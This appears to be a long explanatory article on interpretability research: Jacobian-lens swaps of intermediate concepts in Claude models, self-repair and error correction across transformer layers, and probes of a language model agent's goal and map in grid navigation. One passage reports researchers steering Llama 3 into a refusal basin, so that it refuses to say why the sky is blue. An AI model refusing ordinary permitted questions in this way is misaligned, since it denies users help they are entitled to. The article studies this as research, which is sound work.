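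When the researchers swapped the strategy directions, the answer flipped from A to B in one case and from B to A in the other. Nanda finds this example especially convincing because there is no obvious reason for a full stop to represent a strategy unless the model is going to use it. The strategy is also more abstract than the answer, since "repeat" leads to A only because the previous choice was A. But like the couplet, this example doesn't establish how often the lens would reveal such a decision.

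### Two-hop questions

To answer the question about the spider's legs, the model has to identify the animal and then recall a fact about it. Gurnee and colleagues ran the same kind of swap on 50 such two-hop questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that matched the replacement became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

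They also tested how much of the effect depends specifically on the lens vectors. For 90 two-hop questions, they built a direction for each intermediate without using the lens, by averaging activations over other prompts that implied the same concept. They then split this direction into a part made of up to 25 lens vectors, which typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the much larger remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when they held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values.

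Most of what an ordinary probe would detect about the intermediate therefore affected the answer little, except through the lens directions. This is a more detailed version of the problem with the base-digit transformer, where a probe could read quantities that the output positions didn't use.

Another test shows that the same state can feed different calculations. The researchers replaced the model's internal state for "France" with the one for "China" on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that a single edit couldn't have changed all three answers if each type of question used its own stored version of "France".

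However, the method does not work reliably across subjects. In a larger set that also included months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps worked at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, but no number swaps did. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

### Does the swap carry the answer with it?

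The two-hop results have a simpler possible explanation. The vector for "spider" might overlap with the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" with the one for "6". Swapping the animal vectors would then also insert the new answer, and the model wouldn't need to compute it from "ant".

To rule this out, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate or the answer itself ("8" for "6" in this example) over different ranges of layers. If the animal swap worked only because it carried part of the answer, both swaps should have started to work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier at the median. At that depth, the model represents the animal but presumably hasn't yet computed the number of legs.

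Nanda considers a related explanation, in which the direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could then activate "something French" and "a capital city" in parallel and add them, without a second step that depends on the first. If so, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work about equally well. The layer comparison is evidence against this in Claude.

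The result didn't hold for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. When Nanda and two collaborators built a Jacobian lens for it, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included many closely related pairs, such as France and Paris. Whatever the reason, a successful swap of intermediates doesn't establish two separate steps unless the researcher also compares it with a swap of the answers.

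### A worked example: (4 + 17) × 2 + 7

Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because changing one intermediate value determines exactly what the answer should become. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answers correctly with 49. The calculation has three results:

$$4+17=21,\qquad 21\times2=42,\qquad 42+7=49.$$

In the first third of the network, none of these numbers appears in the lens. All three then begin to rise in the rankings together. Around layer 71 they separate, and they reach the top in the order the calculation uses them.

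| Value | When it reaches the top of the lens | Where changing it flips the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | First, around layer 71 | Around layer 71 |
| 42 | About eight layers later | Around layer 79 |
| 49 | In the final layers | In the last few layers |

The last column comes from a separate steering experiment that didn't use the lens. To replace 21 with another value $v$, the researchers added the difference between the average activations for $v$ and for 21 at a single layer.

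If $v$ were 30, for example, the model should answer $30\times2+7=67$. Changing the first result flipped the answer only around layer 71. Earlier changes had no effect, presumably because the model hadn't finished computing the sum, and later ones came after it had used the sum in the multiplication. Because the two methods agree, the order seen in the lens is unlikely to be an artifact of the lens.

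Swaps on the same sum in Sonnet 4.5 show that the model performs a different operation on each value. Replacing 42 with 63 led it to answer 70, which is $63+7$. Replacing 21 with 63 led it to answer 133, which is $63\times2+7$. If the swaps had only pushed the model toward a number associated with 63, it should have given the same answer both times.

The model seems to combine the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single operation. The lens lists "doubled" but never the 2, and replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is $21\times3+7$. Swapping out the inputs 4 and 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space. Swapping out the 7 made the expected answer more likely, but not the top answer.

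In the sum, the model works forward from the inputs to the answer. Although 49 starts to rise in the rankings early, it reaches the top last and changing it matters only at the end, so there is no evidence that it guides the earlier steps. The tree-searching transformer instead represented the goal first and worked backward from it. The couplet is closer to the tree search, because the final word is present before the words that lead to it. An internal state that appears before the output can therefore be a step toward the answer without being a target that guides the other steps.

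### Line breaks without a visible count

The lens can also miss a quantity that the model is clearly using. When a language model continues a text with lines of roughly equal width, it usually breaks its own lines at about the same width. To do this, it has to track the length of the current line, and earlier interpretability work found that models do represent it.

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short passages of this kind and asked it to continue the passage, state how many characters a line had, or give the first letter of that number. All three tasks depend on the length of a line, and the model did each one correctly on nearly every trial.

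In one passage, no number appeared anywhere in the lens while the model was preparing to continue the text, but the model still broke the line at about the right place. A swap that changed every count in the forties to the matching count in the sixties didn't move the line break.

When the model was asked for the number of characters instead, numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions. It answered "46", and the same swap changed its answer to "65". When it was asked for the first letter of the number, numbers appeared at even more positions, although it never had to write one. The swap changed that answer from "F" to "S". Across 11 passages, the count appeared in the lens when the model had to report it or do something new with it, and was almost completely absent when the model only had to break the line.

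So a model can represent where it is heading even when the lens shows nothing. The desired line width is a simple target, and the model reaches it using information that the lens doesn't translate into number words. The swap edits only the lens directions, so it couldn't alter the line break. A count used only to place a line break may not need to be in a format that helps the model write "forty-six".

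Grammatical tense gives a similar result. The researchers built a probe for past tense and removed the part that overlapped with the J-space. A past-tense sentence moved this probe by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. The model also continued past-tense passages correctly without "past" appearing in the lens.

The lens missed information that the model used in the line-break task, but it can also show information that the model doesn't use for the task at hand. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to continue the passage or name a famous author who wrote in that language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

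A broader experiment suggests that much routine behaviour does not depend on the J-space. At each token, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions, except those for words the model was about to write. The strongest version of this removal brought accuracy on two-hop questions close to zero but barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice tests or on finding answers in a passage. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. This may be because the written steps store results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

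### Single words and small changes

Each lens vector corresponds to one token, so the lens has no vector for a concept that spans several tokens. If the hidden step is "photosynthesis", the lens can show only the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension called the template lens, which averages activations from passages that lead up to a given word. They used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven as the unspoken step in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, which changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". But the template lens sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate step, as the tuned lens does, and researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

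Even a readable list of words doesn't show how the words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might appear together because the model has computed that spiders have eight legs, or because the three words are associated. Gurnee and colleagues also found positions where they couldn't interpret the top words.

The Jacobian is a first-order approximation, so it describes the effect of a very small change. A swap makes a large change, and the model may respond in ways the approximation doesn't predict. Averaging can also hide effects. If a direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the other half, its average effect is zero. Nanda expects these errors to cause more trouble in interventions than in reading. Removing a lens vector probably removes only part of a concept, and pushing harder to remove the rest also increases the error.

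The Jacobian lens finds no readable concepts in the early layers. These layers may not yet contain any concepts that the model could put into words, or they may contain them in a form that a linear map to the final layer can't recover.

### Outside tests and the workspace comparison

Nanda is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives partial access to it. An attempt to reproduce the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B had mixed results. Hidden English words in multilingual tasks could be read and swapped, but the poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate. Nanda says this could be due to experimenter error or to Qwen being a weaker model. The poetry failure also fits earlier Qwen3 results, in which the models mostly retrieved their rhymes late. For now, the evidence for planned rhymes and ordered arithmetic in the lens comes only from Anthropic's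 models.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the paper. According to this theory, the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. They call finding a similar arrangement in a language model a landmark, though neither they nor the Anthropic researchers treat the resemblance as settling whether the model has experiences. In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that about 25 active concepts seemed high compared with the three or four items that human working memory is usually thought to hold.

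Further experiments suggested that many of those 25 aren't separate ideas. After the model read only "shark", the lens also listed "whale", "fish" and "submarine". In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any one time across all the useful layers, and just one or two at a single layer. A word that looks like a target may therefore be listed only because it is associated with another word. Finding "fight" in the lens is weak evidence of a planned rhyme until swapping it for another word changes the line.

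Dehaene and Naccache also proposed testing whether the J-space helps a model hold information over a delay. The Anthropic team tried a version in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at completing the sequence when the gap was long, but not when the two words were next to each other.

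## Whether later layers correct earlier ones

In the arithmetic examples, later layers built on what earlier layers had computed. They might also correct earlier errors. If a model represented a target early in a forward pass, later layers could use that target to adjust the residual stream whenever it moved away from it.

"Correction" can mean three things. In refinement, the prediction improves as each layer adds to the residual stream. In cancellation, a layer writes the opposite of something an earlier layer wrote. In return, later layers restore the outcome the stream was leading to before something disturbed it. Return would be the best evidence that a target guides the layers, because refinement and cancellation can both happen without one.

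### Refinement along a shared path

The logit lens often shows the final prediction emerging gradually over many layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) discuss a possible explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis: the input to each layer is a rough guess at the next token, and the layer reduces the error in that guess. Some of their evidence comes from heads that seem to reduce their own contribution. When they tripled the output of one head in GPT-2 Medium and added it to the head's own input, the head contributed less to the prediction, as if the error it normally reduces were already gone. They also give evidence against the hypothesis, such as complex circuits that don't look like a series of improved guesses.

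In this hypothesis, the error is the difference between the model's guess and the true next token, which the model doesn't have access to. Training can make each layer's additions helpful on average without any layer comparing the guess to a stored target. The additions can also make the guess worse, as in the forgotten chess puzzles, where the last layers replaced a correct move with a wrong one.

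Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, measured the paths that activations take through the layers. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens, ran each chunk through the 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium, and recorded the stream at the last token after every layer. The paths formed a tight bundle, which they approximated with

$$x(t+\tau) = R(t+\tau)\,\Lambda(t,\tau)\,R(t)^\top x(t) + w(t,\tau).$$

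Here $x(t)$ is the stream after layer $t$, and $\tau$ is the number of layers ahead. The matrix $R(t)$ holds the bundle's main axes at layer $t$, and $\Lambda$ stretches the stream along them. The last term, $w$, is whatever this linear rule misses. Although the transformer isn't random, $w$ behaves like Gaussian noise with a mean of zero and a variance of about $0.64\,e^{0.18(t+\tau)}$. This variance grows by roughly 20% per layer. Sarfati and colleagues also turned the rule into a stochastic equation for continuous paths, and the bundles they simulated with it closely resembled the real ones.

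The equation describes how prompts move through the layers as a group. Strings of random tokens followed a similar path to real text, so following that path is unlikely to lead to a particular answer, although a linear classifier could tell the two groups apart at every layer. The paths also spread out with depth, and nothing in the equation returns a path that strays to the course it would otherwise have taken.

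### Adjacent layers that cancel each other

If layers only built on one another, their contributions to the stream should be unrelated or point in similar directions. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers often oppose each other instead. With $c_i$ for everything that layer $i$ adds to the stream, their measure is the cosine similarity

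$$\cos(c_i, c_{i+1}) = \frac{c_i\cdot c_{i+1}}{\|c_i\|\,\|c_{i+1}\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Averaged over about 100,000 tokens, it was around −0.2 for adjacent layers. Layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively aligned. The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

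A value of −0.2 is large for vectors with 4,096 coordinates. Patrawala and colleagues count anything below −0.1 as a correction, which is about six standard deviations from the average for random vectors. Real layers use only some of the available directions, so they also compared adjacent layers' contributions on different tokens. Against that baseline, −0.1 was still about three standard deviations from the average.

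The pattern was absent 5% of the way through OLMo 7B's training and had begun to appear by 21%, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. It also appears in Gemma 2, which normalizes each layer's output as well as its input, and in OLMo 2, which normalizes only the output. This counts against the explanation that layers overshoot because normalizing their input removes information about the stream's length, so that the next layer has to trim the excess.

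The researchers tested for a causal link by scaling one layer's contribution up or down before the next layer read it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and the response was roughly linear. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes wrote in the missing direction, mostly in early layers.

The next layer opposes some parts of the earlier layer's contribution more than others. For a small change $\Delta$ in its input, the layer's response is about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is its Jacobian, and the layer works against the change if $\Delta^\top J\Delta < 0$. The researchers split the earlier layer's contribution into directions using the eigenvectors of $\tfrac12(J+J^\top)$. Among the 50 directions where the contribution was strongest, many had eigenvalues near −1, so the next layer removed about one unit for every unit written. Another group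 had eigenvalues near 0.5, so the next layer reinforced them. In layer pairs without the pattern, the eigenvalues clustered around 0.

Patrawala and colleagues call their explanation "propose-and-reject". At the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might propose "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might use the context to remove the wrong ones. This fits their finding that corrections are most common at numbers, punctuation and newlines, where some models also store a planned rhyme. But they didn't test the hypothesis, and a layer could reject "thousand" from the preceding digits without representing where the text is heading.

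### Removing a component and finding that the output survives

Researchers had already seen something like correction when they tried to disable parts of a model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and replaced one attention layer's output with outputs from other prompts. In one example, when they replaced layer 18's output, attention layer 20 contributed more to the model's original answer, and late MLPs lowered that answer's logit less than before. These later changes usually made up for only part of the replaced layer's effect.

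Rushing and Nanda measured this self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect, $\mathrm{DE}$, is the amount it adds to the correct token's logit without going through later components. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit is removed and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. This self-repair appeared in all the model families tested, but its size varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

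Some of this correction is a side effect of normalization. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the other components' contributions to the logits grow. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this offsets 30% of a head's direct effect.

Cancellation explains another part of self-repair. Suppose one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39% of the self-repair in a GPT-2 Small circuit to two heads that suppress copied words.

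That circuit completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads normally copy the name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three lowers the logit gap between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. They ranked every other head by how much more it mattered once the three were gone. This ranking identified the backups with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage gave a score of only 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads.

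Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such compensation is already present before anyone removes anything. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of deleting these neurons, they adjusted the signal by degrees. The contribution of a later component $r$ followed a straight line,

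$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\lambda=1$ is the normal run, $\lambda=0$ removes the difference between true and false, and $\lambda=-1$ inserts the signal for the opposite answer. A negative $\gamma_r$ makes the component a counterweight, since it supports the correct answer more as the main signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted intermediate values fairly well.

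This can be compatible with the idea of dormant backups, even though the two seem to conflict. A component with $\mathrm{own}_r=2$ and $\gamma_r=-2$ contributes 0 on a normal run and 2 when the signal is gone, so it looks dormant even though its response to the signal never changes. The mechanisms may still differ, since *Copy Suppression* found that backup heads repair the output differently from suppressing heads.

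Rushing and Nanda suggest that the backup heads respond to a signal that a name still needs copying, and that the earlier heads normally clear this signal. Such a signal would represent an unfinished task, which is closer to a target than simple cancellation is. But it wouldn't need to represent "Mary", because the name is still in the prompt and a backup head can copy it from there.

### Cancellation without a target

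A two-coordinate example shows how a network can look as though it corrects errors without representing a target. Suppose the first coordinate of the stream is the logit for "left" minus the logit for "right", and the stream starts at $(0,0)$. Layer 1 writes $a=(4,0)$. Layer 2 always writes

$$b = \left(-\tfrac12 h_1,\ 1\right),$$

where $h_1$ is the first coordinate it receives. In this case $b=(-2,1)$, so the stream ends at $(2,1)$ and the agent goes left.

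The cosine similarity of $a$ and $b$ is −0.89. Doubling $a$ makes it −0.97, so layer 2 appears to adapt. Layer 1 contributed 4 to the final logit gap, but removing $a$ lowers the gap by only 2, from 2 to 0. The difference counts as 2 units of self-repair. If a disturbance adds 6 to the first coordinate between the layers, only 3 remains at the end.

But layer 2 has no information about which exit the agent should reach. If the disturbance is −6 instead, the first coordinate falls from 4 to −2. Layer 2 changes it to −1, and the agent goes right.

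Now suppose the second coordinate stores a target $g$, equal to 4 for the left exit and −4 for the right. Layer 2 reads it and adds this to the first coordinate:

$$\tfrac12(g-h_1) = -\tfrac12 h_1 + \tfrac12 g.$$

This is the same cancellation plus a push toward the target.

| First coordinate before layer 2 | After the cancelling layer | After the target-reading layer, with $g=4$ |
|---|---|---|
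| 4, undisturbed | 2, goes left | 4, goes left |
| −2, after the disturbance | −1, goes right | 1, goes left |

Both versions of layer 2 cut the disturbance from 6 to 3, so measuring how much of it survives can't tell them apart. Changing the target to $g=-4$ does distinguish them, because the target-reading layer then takes the disturbed value from −2 to −3, while the cancelling layer still takes it to −1.

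### Activations that drift back toward familiar regions

In dynamical systems, an attractor is a state that nearby paths move toward. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, looked for this behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. They reduced its activations to the two dimensions that captured the most variation, then moved the residual stream to different points on that plane and let the remaining layers run. After moves at layers 7, 15 and 23, the stream recovered fairly well toward its undisturbed path. After moves at the first layer, it often ended far from that path, and recovery was even worse after moves at the last layer. The paper describes the attractor-like behaviour as strongest in the lower layers, which doesn't fit these results very well.

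The test used one standard prompt and measured the path, not whether the model still predicted the same next word. The plane also covers only two dimensions out of 4,096, so two activations could land on the same point of the plane and still represent different answers.

Smaller disturbances give a clearer picture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turned activations at an early layer toward a chosen direction and measured the change near the end of the network. Small turns had almost no effect, and larger ones eventually broke through. They compared directions for concepts such as gender and wealth with mixtures of two such directions, and modelled the response as

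$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|f_i\cdot v|^p\Big),$$

where $v$ is the disturbance, the $f_i$ are the concept directions, the $w_i$ are their weights, and $F$ is a function that turns the sum into a response. With $p=2$, a mixture breaks through as easily as a pure concept, once each concept's own sensitivity is taken into account. The median for concept directions was 2.30, compared with about 2 for random ones. By this formula, an equal mixture has to be about 5% larger to break through. Concept directions also had a $p$ above 2 in the other five models tested.

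If the resistance to small changes is error correction, it filters out noise and lets recognisable concepts through. It would do little to stop one target from replacing another, because a wrong target is also a recognisable concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that the resistance may have nothing to do with error correction.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that activations from real text sit in separate basins, regions where the layers bring nearby activations closer together. Artificial activations with similar statistics lacked these separate basins, but after more layers the model processed them increasingly like natural ones. The layers therefore seem to correct activations toward ones that real text could produce.

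Correction by later layers doesn't necessarily return an activation to its original basin. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, researchers found one basin for refusing a request and another for complying. They asked why the sky is blue and pushed the activation for the first token of the response into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and its later activations tended to stay in that basin. This may be partly because the model was also processing the refusal it had already begun to write, but the example shows how a robust model can settle on the wrong outcome.

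### Return to the same answer

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) come closer to testing whether a damaged run returns to the clean one, because they compare it with the clean run that should give the same answer. They trained a ten-layer transformer without MLPs to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted some of the numbers. The model had never seen corrupted sequences in training, but it still gave the right next number about half the time when 40% of the positions were corrupted.

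In successful runs, the residual stream at the final position kept a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the clean run across layers. In failed runs, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. So the successful runs mostly stayed close to the clean run, with little sign that they diverged and then recovered. In larger language models, this measure separated the two groups less clearly. A probe on the first layer could often predict which runs would fail, with an average score of 0.78, though some of that may reflect how badly the prompt was damaged.

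Activation patching suggests how the model recovers. At the first layer, restoring the clean activation at a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring it at an intact one. By layers 3 and 4, the intact positions had more effect, and in later layers almost all the effect was at the final position. The model seems to get the information it needs from the intact numbers. From 2, 4, 8 and 10, it can infer the rule again without having stored 12 as a target.

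A convincing test would start with a target that researchers can locate and replace. They would disturb another part of the stream in the same forward pass without changing the target, strongly enough to change the answer if later layers were prevented from responding. With those layers running normally, the model should still give the original answer. If the researchers then swapped the target and applied the same disturbance, the later layers should push toward the new answer. They would also have to block attention to the prompt so that the model couldn't work out the answer again.

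None of these studies does all of this. The nearest behaviour in language models appears in the text they write. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models (2026)* recorded Llama 3.3 70B interrupting itself and returning to the topic, but that happens over many forward passes.

The tree-searching transformer would be a good model for the full test, since researchers already know where it stores the goal and each step of the climb. It would probably fail, though, because each layer climbs from the last node written. Replacing that node partway through should make the later layers climb from the wrong node, even with the correct goal still stored at the final position.

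## A language model agent walking to a goal square

In a grid with a marked goal square, researchers can always work out the best next move and compare it with what a language model does and represents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used such grids to study GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that writes a chain of thought before it answers. The model had to walk an agent to the goal one move at a time. The prompt shows where the goal is, so the goal's location counts as a target representation only if the model represents it at the tokens where it chooses its move.

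### The grids and the best move

The prompt gives the grid as text, with one token per cell. A 7×7 grid, the smallest size in the study, could look like this:

```
  0 1 2 3 4 5 6
0 # # # # # # #
1 # _ G _ _ _ #
2 # _ # # # _ #
3 # _ _ A _ _ #
4 # _ _ _ _ _ #
5 # _ _ _ _ _ #
6 # # # # # # #
```

The agent (A) is at row 3, column 3, and the goal (G) is at row 1, column 2. Going left around the inner wall takes five moves and going right takes seven, so left is the only best move.

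Arghal and colleagues used grids of up to 15×15 cells, ranging from open rooms to dense mazes. They found the best moves with A*, a standard algorithm for shortest paths, and measured how often the model chose one. Its accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model therefore doesn't seem to rely on a habit such as heading for one corner.

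The model saw the whole grid because hiding parts of it caused a different kind of failure. When parts were hidden, GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly and walked toward known dead ends, as did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model.

### A key with no door

In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. The agent reached the goal in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal.

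The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward it. Wrong moves were rare (accuracy was 97.2%), and some would go toward the key by chance. In a third set of grids, two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it, but with about 100 pairs of runs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

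The model may have learned in training that keys are usually worth collecting in games. The prompt may also lead the agent to collect them, because the instructions for these grids explain at length how keys open doors. Either way, the agent's path depends on more than the goal square.

### Goal-directedness measured from behaviour

An agent that makes a wrong move may not be heading for the goal, or it may be unable to find the way. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two cases, so researchers have proposed other behavioural measures of goal-directedness.

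*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a goal by how well it predicts an agent's behaviour. The researcher writes the goal as a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every level of average utility an agent could reach, the method finds the most random policy that reaches it, because that policy adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the goal. The score depends on how well the best of these policies predicts the agent's moves. Random movement gets the lowest score, but an agent that heads for the goal and often gets lost also gets a low one.

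To separate effort from ability, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare an agent's performance with what its own capabilities would allow:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{capable}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

Here $R$ is the reward, and "capable" means that the agent fully uses its abilities. In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. A separate test shows how accurately it can measure a single block. If towers averaged 15 cm with random choices, 16.2 cm with full use of that skill, and 15.9 cm when the model built them, its score would be $(15.9-15)/(16.2-15)=0.75$. Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks,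 often because they took too few measurements.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective, because the result depends on how the researcher describes the goal. A mouse that walks toward a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that stops its hunger, and all three goals can predict the same steps. The useless key is another example, because "reach the goal" and "reach the goal and collect any key" predict the same moves on grids without keys.

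Arghal and colleagues therefore also tried to decode the model's internal map of where the agent, the goal and the walls were, so that they could judge its moves by that map instead of the real grid.

### Decoding a map

The probe reads activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, just before the model starts to reason. These are formatting tokens that come after the grid, so they can only get information about it through attention.

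Each training example pairs an activation with the coordinates $(x,y)$ of one cell. The probe classifies that cell as agent, goal, wall, open or outside the grid. To draw a whole map, the researchers keep the activation fixed and run the probe on every cell.

A non-linear probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units classified about 70% to 76% of cells correctly, depending on grid size. It worked best at layer 15, the middle of the three layers tested. A linear probe reached only 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues report this figure as an average in the paper, but their conference slides give it as the result for 15×15 grids, with 20% to 32% for smaller ones.

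The decoded maps show only roughly where the goal is. Depending on grid size, the probe labelled the true goal cell correctly 83% to 99% of the time, but it also labelled nearby cells as the goal. On 15×15 grids, only 7% of the cells it labelled as the goal were correct, which implies about 12 labelled cells per map. The single most probable cell was the true goal on 80% of 7×7 grids and 20% of 15×15 grids. The average distance between the decoded and true goal positions grew from 0.78 to 2.33 steps.

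### What the gap between the probes means

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model stores the map non-linearly. But their linear probe couldn't have drawn an accurate map even if the activation had contained one in a simple linear form. For each label $c$, it computes

$$s_c(h,x,y) = w_c\cdot h + a_c x + b_c y + k_c,$$

where $h$ is the activation and the other letters are learned numbers. The probe gives the cell whichever label scores highest.

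Within one grid, the activation $h$ is the same for every cell, so the linear probe can only divide the grid into solid blocks with straight edges, at most one block per label. Changing $h$ can shift these edges but can't change their direction. In the example grid, walls surround the open cells, so no single block can contain all the walls without also containing those cells. The non-linear probe can combine $h$ with the coordinates, so it doesn't have this limit.

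A fairer linear test gives every cell its own output, so the probe doesn't need coordinates as input. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Represented but Not Used*, using GPT-OSS-20B on 5×5 grids that the agent had only partly explored. Their linear probe labelled 96.3% of cells correctly as free, blocked or unseen, compared with about 61% for guessing the most common label at each position. The grids were smaller and the prompt listed the known cells by their coordinates, so the result may not carry over to the larger grids. But it shows that this model can represent a map linearly.

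Another result from Arghal and colleagues supports this explanation of the gap. They trained linear and non-linear probes to predict the distance to the goal, which doesn't involve asking about particular cells. The two kinds of probe did about equally well, both off by about three steps on average.

The non-linear probe may also build part of the map itself. If the activation held only the goal's row and column, the probe could still mark the right cell by comparing them with each cell's coordinates, even though the model had no map. The probe can also learn that the edges of a grid are always walls, which accounts for 24 of the 49 cells in a 7×7 grid. As with the maze-solving transformers, some of the accuracy therefore comes from features that every grid shares. One control would be to give the trained probe an activation from another grid of the same size and measure how much accuracy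 remains.

### Wrong moves that fit the decoded map

Arghal and colleagues next tested whether the decoded map could explain the model's mistakes. At each step, they took the most probable cells for the agent and the goal and used A* to find the best moves on that map. On average across grid sizes, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one.

Suppose the model moves right in the example grid, which is a mistake because the route to the left is two moves shorter. Suppose also that the decoded map is correct except that it places the goal one cell too far to the right, at row 1, column 3. On that map, both routes take six moves, so moving right counts as a best move. The researchers would therefore attribute the mistake to a slightly wrong map.

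This test can be easy to pass. In the example, the decoded map allows two of the four possible moves, so a model choosing at random would pass half the time. To interpret the 58%, we need to know how many wrong moves would fit a map with equally large errors in random directions. According to the conference slides, even more moves fit the decoded maps when the researchers allow several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but adding candidates also makes any move more likely to count as right.

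Overall, the model's moves fit the real grid better than the decoded map. On 7×7 grids, 2.7% of moves were wrong on the real grid, while 9.9% were wrong on the map. When the two disagreed about a move, the model usually followed the real grid: 8.6% of all moves were right only on the real grid, and 1.3% were right only on the map. On 15×15 grids, these two kinds of move were about equally common. So the probe must miss information that the model uses, especially on small grids.

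Luo and colleagues found a different pattern of errors. They trained a linear probe to predict how far each possible move would leave the agent from the goal. At 37.5% of decision points, the probe correctly identified the best move but GPT-OSS-20B chose a worse one. The reverse happened at only 0.1%. In their grids, the model's mistakes usually came from failing to use information it had, so an inaccurate map can't be the general explanation for them.

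### How reasoning changes what the probes can read

After the model had written its reasoning, the map became harder to decode. The probe's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. It found the true goal cell 56% of the time, down from 83%, while its ability to find walls didn't change.

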